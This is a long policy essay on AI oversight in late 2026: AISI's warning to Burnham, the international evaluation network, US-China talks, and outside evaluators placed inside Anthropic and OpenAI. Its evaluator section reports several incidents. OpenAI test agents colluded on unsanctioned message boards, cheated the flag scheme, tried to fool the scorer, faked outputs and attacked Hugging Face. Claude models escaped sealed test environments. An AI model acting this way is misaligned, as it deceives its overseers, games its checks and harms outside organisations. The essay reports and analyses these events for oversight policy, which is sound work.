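In the sentence that Burnham read to MPs, the directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much, and that shortages of computing power and new training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it. They also acknowledged that many of their statistics were the companies' own internal estimates.

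They were firmer about the state of safety research. Current techniques have "significant limitations", they wrote, and "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they added that no known method fully ensures a model acts as its developers intend. AISI is well placed to make these claims because it has spent three years trying to defeat the safeguards. Someone who thinks self-improvement is decades away could accept both claims, since neither depends on a forecast.

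The warning lost some of its uncertainty as it spread. The Associated Press changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which expresses much less uncertainty. Burnham read out the original wording but also told MPs that "we're at the tipping point", whereas the directors' letter, as reported, supports only the possibility of one.

Burnham responded quickly at home. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the directors signed off their warning letter, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. 10 Downing Street says he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. AISI had been briefing him during the same few days, so its advice may have influenced the calls. The letter then made that advice public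 at Burnham's request.

His new cabinet committee on AI is responsible for pursuing the technology's opportunities and managing its dangers, and could turn later AISI findings into decisions across departments. It was only days old at the start of December, so there is no record to judge it by.

None of this placed new obligations on developers. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. De Zoete and Burnikell took a gentler approach, although they had noted that companies decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their limits. According to Inc. Russia, AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk.

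## Cooperation between institutes, and the place of the United States and China

Developers can ignore the standards that AISI is writing if Britain is the only country to adopt them. Testers in different countries also need to measure models in the same way, or a company can quote whichever result suits it. Since 2024, governments have had a forum for agreeing on methods, which includes the United States but not China. President Trump rejects global rules for AI, which conflicts with the British government's aim of a worldwide agreement by the end of 2027.

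### The international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they set themselves four aims:

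- *Research*: study the risks and abilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results.
- *Testing*: develop common practices, which might include joint tests and swapping the results of national ones.
- *Guidance*: agree on how to interpret test results.
- *Inclusion*: give information and tools to countries at every level of development.

The members qualified all four aims with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could share none of its results without breaking a promise.

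In early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2024 the members had wanted to help governments understand the dangers of AI and to suggest ways of reducing them, but since San Diego they have concentrated more narrowly on how to measure what a model does. British officials attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The new name probably also suited the US government, whose Commerce Department had removed "Safety" from the US centre's name six months earlier.

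The renamed network has mostly produced advice for testers. In February 2026 its members published their points of agreement on automated evaluations and the questions they had not settled. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first full guide, written for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, improve elicitation, keep records and trace faults.

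Differences in test settings can make institutes' results hard to compare. AISI's estimates of what a model can do change greatly with the token limit it sets, so two institutes using different limits could publish very different figures for the same model without either making an error. A minister comparing the figures might wrongly conclude that one institute was incompetent.

Three members also published papers of their own. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI product, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's advised testers who are short of money and time to ask first which decision a result would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether longer ones are worthwhile.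 France's paper is probably the most useful to most members, since few have a budget close to AISI's.

### What the joint tests can show

In 2025 the members tested two openly published models in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated the same harmful requests into each language and compared the answers, using both people and a second model as graders. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic graders both varied by language. Translations also had to make sense locally, because a literal translation of a request for help with fraud may describe a payment system that nobody in the country uses.

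In a later exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, the members tested how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. They focused more on the problems of testing agents than on ranking the models. This was sensible, because institutes that can't yet run a test in the same way learn little from comparing scores. It also means that these exercises shouldn't be read as safety checks on the models involved.

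Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely. In April 2024, their institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI's index of its work lists two joint evaluations of unreleased models from late 2024, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

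Those bilateral tests were closer to what the public might imagine an international network doing, but they depended on both governments having access to the models. The network's own exercises can include every member only if they use models that every member can get.

### Gains and limits for a small institute

An institute with ten technical staff in a country that has no frontier developer can use AISI's public Inspect software and ready-made tests. It can follow the network's guide and avoid some mistakes that better-funded testers have made. Its staff can learn by taking part in a joint exercise, and perhaps by spending time at a larger institute, though public agreements on this are mostly between pairs of countries. Australia's institute signed one with AISI in May 2026 to collaborate on best practice and share research findings, and Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on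 advanced AI in June.

The institute can also do testing that AISI can't easily do for it. Its staff know which frauds are common in their country and how people there phrase a question, and they can tell whether a translated answer is dangerous or merely garbled. They can use their own languages to test products already on sale and report weaknesses that testers working in English would miss. This also helps the larger institutes, since an attacker anywhere can write to a chatbot in Kiswahili.

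Early access to closed models is much harder to share. Membership of the network gives no right to it, and if AISI passed GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off to nine other institutes, OpenAI would be unlikely to send it the next model. AISI can share warnings and methods, and sometimes results.

A ready-made cyber range would save a small institute a great deal of work, but sharing it widely makes it more likely that models will learn the solution. Canada's paper recognised this problem and proposed selective disclosure, which means that the smallest institutes will often receive the less sensitive tests. These institutes also have little influence over launch dates. A developer might delay a launch by a week for the American or British institute, but probably not for Kenya's.

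### The American position

The United States has stayed in the network since the change of president, and the July 2026 membership list still included it. The network met in San Diego, and NIST announced the February findings in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's new guide also complements one of NIST's own documents. The US centre is short of money and has largely stopped publishing assessments, so it may do less in the network than it once did.

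On 1 September, a White House official said Washington would press the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). The next day, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed American guidelines at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina. The guidelines urge governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

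The text the ministers agreed is milder than that. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains no objection to new regulators and does not mention AI by name. Ministers committed to relying on existing rules for each sector where they can, limiting new regulation to gaps in those rules, and considering what is lost when people adopt a technology late. They also supported international standards and "voluntary international cooperation". A government could set up independent testing of frontier models and honestly argue that it was filling a gap left by existing regulators.

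Leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their summit near Miami in December. The principles are not binding and leave Britain more freedom than the headlines suggest. In their accompanying statement, the ministers also promised to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with a single set of global rules.

Trump has been blunter than his negotiators. In September he dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (2026). He seemed slightly more cautious at a summit in Shenzhen in November, though he still opposed any globalist regulation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. American experts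 could continue discussing test methods abroad under this policy, as long as the result was not called a treaty.

### China's institutes and the state

China has no single body like AISI. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which brings together universities, laboratories and research institutes, some with close ties to the state. The association represents Chinese AI safety work abroad, and its members do their own research and testing. It resembles the international network, which has no Chinese members, more than a government laboratory.

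In China, the government itself writes the guidance and the rules. On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative remedies. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented it as part of an effort to keep AI controllable. Publishing a framework is not external oversight. Some Chinese institutes can test developers' models, but an institute that answers to the state is unlikely to publish a finding that embarrasses the government. The same doubt now applies to the US centre, so the United States compares less favourably with China on this point than it did in 2024.

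Chinese officials want international rules to come through the United Nations, where every country has a voice and the Americans can't choose the members. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In August, Beijing criticised a reported American plan to tell members of a US-backed AI partnership that they could not join duplicate initiatives. In Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), Lin Jian, another foreign ministry spokesman, called for an end to "camp-based confrontation". The principle is attractive, and it also suits China, which other countries have left out of their group.

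There is a good deal of mistrust about safety itself. Shortly before the North Carolina meeting, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China.

Outsiders can nevertheless test the many Chinese models with public weights. In 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI can therefore estimate what Chinese open models can do soon after their release. It has no comparable knowledge of models that Chinese developers do not release, and it would lose most of the knowledge it has if those companies stopped publishing weights.

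### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither government committed to testing a model, showing one to the other or letting anyone else inspect it.

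Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described more ambitious cooperation on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If they do, Chinese and American officials will be discussing the network's main subject without the rest of the network. Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their meeting in China that month, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two leaders did not put this in a written statement. It is unclear whether their meeting counted as the promised exchange.

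The incident channel is the most practical part. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, officials would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered it. Such a call requires much less trust than an inspection. But it works only if the government making the call already knows what happened, and developers usually find out first.

Chinese officials deny that talking directly to Washington means giving up on the UN. A reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue, which looked closer to the American approach, marked a change of position. He answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that the bilateral talks were also important (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

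### Four guardrails and a compact

Andy Burnham took his own plan to the UN General Assembly in the same week. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026, and he offered to use it to broker a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he told MPs what it should contain. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants agreement on four guardrails:

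1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

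The third principle is external oversight, and the second would give outside checkers much of the information they need. A government could require both, and an inspector could verify them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first, as AISI's directors had just admitted in their letter to Burnham. The fourth is too broad to test. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles need a great deal of work, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Burnham and his team had apparently been drafting them over the weekend before the hearing.

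He wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to propose standards before the Miami meeting, but they had not appeared by 4 December. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, pointed out that fully developed standards would take years, so the first version will presumably be an outline.

Officials don't expect much from the Miami summit. According to the Greek account, the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate it, there will be no separate session on technology, and British officials plan to promote the guardrails in private conversations. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects detailed talks only in 2027, with the agenda taking shape in early meetings up to March. That timetable is normal for diplomacy, but Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would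 be too late to agree on safeguards, and his own compact is due that month.

Burnham also offered AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. He didn't say whether this means training their staff, advising them or running tests at their request. Training would fit easily into the network. Testing at another government's request would be more valuable but harder, because AISI has little more than 100 technical staff and would have to ask the developer before sharing anything it learned from an unreleased model.

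### Can Britain be an honest broker?

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have responded publicly to the November plan in its first few days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already argued in September that governments should prepare together for rogue AI, but conceded that it is hard for so many countries to agree. An unnamed Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. An unnamed person close to the discussions thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

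Burnham has some good arguments for the role. Britain brought the United States and China together at Bletchley Park in 2023, and both signed the declaration. Its institute is the best funded of its kind and has found fault with both American and Chinese models. Britain is also not a serious contender in the AI race. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that it can't match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. That weakness is useful in a broker, because a proposal from London is less likely to be a trick to slow a rival down.

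Companies are also willing to attend. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace, where the King launched a set of principles on AI and human dignity. The organisers did not intend the principles as a basis for regulation, so the executives risked little by attending.

A broker also has to be independent of both sides, and Britain has a weak case on that point. AISI needs American companies' models, and the White House showed in September that it could delay access to them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan saying that Britain had used meetings, including discussions at the UN General Assembly, to retain AISI's early access. Burnham's government was therefore seeking a favour from the United States in the same week that he presented himself as neutral.

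Britain has also tended to follow Washington on declarations. It joined the United States in refusing to sign one at the 2025 Paris summit. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration on frontier AI. According to *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), it proposed mandatory checks before release, independent evaluation and the exchange of data on serious incidents, but no common rules or penalties. Australia signed, having just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed information on a government website without authorisation. Britain did not sign, although the declaration's aims are very close to Burnham's guardrails. The Armenian news site Mitk cites a person familiar with the government's thinking as saying that ministers feared formal agreements would alienate the White House. Wendy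 Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, thought that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could.

AISI may not look neutral to Beijing either. It coordinates a network without Chinese members, and it assessed Kimi K3 with an American centre whose official tasks include looking for hidden dangers in foreign AI. The finding may be accurate, but Chinese officials have no reason to treat the two bodies that produced it as impartial.

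The United States and China may not need a broker. They announced their own dialogue three days after Burnham's speech in New York. Each seems to prefer winning to cooperating, which is roughly how Chatham House (2026) explained the failure of international AI governance. Its March report judged coordination close to impossible for now and advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who led the G20's response to the financial crash, but that cooperation came after the banks had failed.

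Some British officials describe the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which differs from brokering. A coalition could start with the countries that already want independent checks and leave a place for the two largest producers, the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries. Robert Trager of Oxford University, writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, saw little hope of a binding treaty between them at present. He proposed a new international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that set standards for global finance.

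Standards are probably Britain's best chance, because governments can adopt the same test method without trusting one another or signing anything. Bessent's remarks suggest that even Washington and Beijing might exchange information on testing. But Chinese testers are more likely to use methods they helped to write, and they have no seat in the network where AISI does most of this work with other governments. As the network's coordinator, Britain could propose inviting them as observers, but it would need agreement from the same White House that it had just persuaded to let AISI see new models.

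## Private evaluators and voluntary promises

A private evaluator needs only the developer's consent to examine an American company's model, without a treaty, ministerial backing or a place in the international network. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave that consent more freely than before, partly because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September both promised to let outsiders work inside the company. No law required these promises, and the companies can still withdraw them.

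### The evaluators and who pays them

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its early work with developers was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes trial evaluations for which OpenAI and Anthropic provided some non-public access and free computing, and argues that outside evaluators need formal agreements.

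By 2026 METR was testing models before release, reviewing parts of Anthropic's risk reports and trying to get past the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. It spent three weeks testing these monitoring systems at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, three weeks at OpenAI. METR found new weaknesses in both exercises, according to its list of its work. Its broadest project was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal information. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without its developer's permission, but could not have made them very robust.

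Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

Most of these groups are non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Money is less of a problem for METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This is about seven times what the US centre gets in a year, although METR may have to make it last for several. METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free access and tokens from companies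 including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as its *Featured Research* acknowledges. Irregular is a business with investors and paying customers, so it has more to lose by offending a developer.

Until recently, evaluators mostly saw nearly finished models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses too much, partly because it can't show how well a company monitors a model it already uses internally. Apollo stood to gain work from this argument, but the events of July 2026 support it.

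### Six days at OpenAI

On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a hacking test, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and capture a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents were stuck from the start. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

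OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at the company for six days in total, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The investigators took no fee, although OpenAI paid for tokens that METR valued at about $400,000.

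*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that decided its task had no legitimate solution. It set up a message board in a software store that all of OpenAI's agents could reach, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had posted, and the group soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task.

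After the cheat, the agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for getting a flag improperly, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some ended their own runs to produce information for the others. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious upload that made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated files. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

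The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to understand the scorer. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the solutions would not have removed the main motive. With six days and the right records, the three outside investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of its own accident, which is the best evidence in this case that private oversight can work.

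What they could not check was also substantial:

- *Other dates.* OpenAI set the period under review, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 19 July they took over part of OpenAI's own testing infrastructure, and nobody outside the company has investigated that episode.
- *The company's conduct.* The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.
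- *The main model.* An unreleased model was behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it, so the investigators couldn't put questions to it or rerun the events under different conditions.
- *The records.* In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the output. The cases that the investigators saw were small and easy to spot, but a better fake would have been harder to count.

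There was also too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. In one case it described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was malicious, though no evidence showed that it did so on purpose. Still, an outside investigator free to choose its tools would probably not have relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

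OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except the outline of the agreement, and it commented on tone and emphasis. METR (2026) promised to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and states at the start of the report that OpenAI had not, except where noted. OpenAI published its own report the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

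Some readers thought these terms disqualified the work. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited to the next one. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The criticism of the terms is fair, but it doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. The investigators published an unflattering account, listed what they had not seen, and spoke freely afterwards. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, added that the agents had used four message boards, not one, and at least two channels on the open internet.

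The weakness is that OpenAI could leave out relevant events. METR had to accept OpenAI's dates and couldn't confirm that they began with the first serious breach, whereas an air crash investigator decides which days matter.

### The tests with Irregular

Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026, in cyber tests it ran with Irregular. Claude models reached the open internet from environments that should have been sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, and METR began investigating.

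An evaluator that helps to run a test can't also be the independent witness when the test goes wrong, however competent it is. Leaving such tests to governments wouldn't be enough either, since AISI's own agents reached real people in July. After the incidents at both companies, METR proposed that developers log cases of AI agents acting against people's wishes and give the worst cases to independent researchers, or at least have them check the company's investigation. A second private evaluator can do that, as METR is doing here, but only if the developer invites it.

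METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models already on public sale, and had later probed its systems. It believes that neither attack reached sensitive information. A developer can reasonably ask how a small non-profit would protect much more valuable secrets. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this concern by having the evaluators work in the companies' own offices, on company equipment.

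### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Each company delivered something quite different.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models remain off limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the hidden text. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both developers were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic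 seems to have conceded much of this.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later. The terms vary, as they do at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | With Anthropic's approval |
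| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | After redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Released models only |
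| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some lessons public |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

The arrangements at OpenAI are useful, but they are not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it, and Apollo thinks the public knows least about such models.

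Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months. They can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can't publish what they hear unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, practicality or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

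Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

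OpenAI's treatment of its staff has made the promise harder to believe. In the autumn it fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator which records to ask for.

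Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a buyout offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests it values its independence. However, the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers.

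Accenture is the hardest case among Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. METR meets that standard much better, and it is reassuring that Anthropic gave METR greater access than Accenture.

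Anthropic compared the METR arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people may well be able to check a few important claims, which would still be useful. A bigger flaw in the comparison is that Anthropic can end its arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

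No outside authority enforces the September promises at either company. An evaluator could perhaps enforce its own contract, but the public has none. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee will therefore have facts that the public won't, but it is part of OpenAI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other cases that he described as a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The suit would be a slow way to inspect a model, but it might eventually force out more information than any of the pilots.

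### The accord's auditors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for a partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that doesn't specify how much the auditor may see, who chooses it or what it may publish. METR's place inside Anthropic would satisfy this wording, and a consultant's review of a single chapter presumably would too.

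The accord is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. But the signatories promised to hire auditors by the end of December, so journalists can at least check whether they met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI both present their embedded evaluators as meeting the commitment. The other four had yet to hire auditors.

The White House showed its influence over these companies when it asked two of them to hold back models from AISI, and it could insist on strong audits in the same informal way. But President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and his officials have stopped most of the US centre's public reports, so the White House seems unlikely to demand auditors who publish freely.

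### Who should choose the auditor?

The most developed proposal for making private evaluators independent is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They start from the complaint that AI safety claims depend on the companies' own tests or on testers whom the companies select. (This overlooks AISI and the US centre, though both need the companies' consent.) They recommend four changes:

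1. A federal clearinghouse would oversee AI auditing firms.
2. It would accredit them against minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in would pay fees, which would support auditors, including new ones.
4. The clearinghouse, not the developer, would assign an auditor to each audit.

The last of these is the most valuable because developers would still pay for audits but could not reward a lenient auditor with more work or drop a strict one. Pooled fees would also help groups that lack METR's donors. However, the scheme needs several qualified auditors for each kind of test. Neutral assignment makes little difference if, for example, only one group can assess scheming well.

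The opt-in is the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent, but the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. A White House that could stop the US centre from publishing might also pressure the officials who assign the auditors. Congress could reduce this risk by having the clearinghouse assign auditors at random from an accredited list.

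California legislators have tried two narrower ideas. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with public information about each and a way to report misconduct. The register would have made bad auditors easier to trace, but the bill didn't require developers to hire competent auditors. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection is a strong reason for companies to take part, but it could weaken the claims of people harmed by a certified model. Certifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to be lenient. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits in its frontier AI law.

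### What company auditors have that METR lacks

Financial auditing shows that oversight can work even when the audited company pays for it. Large American companies choose and pay their auditors. But the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts, so a company that fires a difficult auditor has to hire another. Auditors also answer to a board that Congress created in 2002, and investors can sue them.

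In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The evaluators ask for much the same rule in their open letter, and Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would probably break it.

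Legally requiring AI companies to be audited would change METR's position more than another $71 million would. OpenAI could still argue about redactions, but it couldn't refuse an investigation, and the law could let the investigators set the dates.

Accountants also have agreed rules to check a company's figures against, such as how to value unsold stock. Evaluators have started to write theirs. Transluce will report its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with another evaluator's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. One claim that Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control. There is no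 agreed rule yet for how much evidence a claim like that needs.

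## Can oversight work without the consent of the countries where AI is made?

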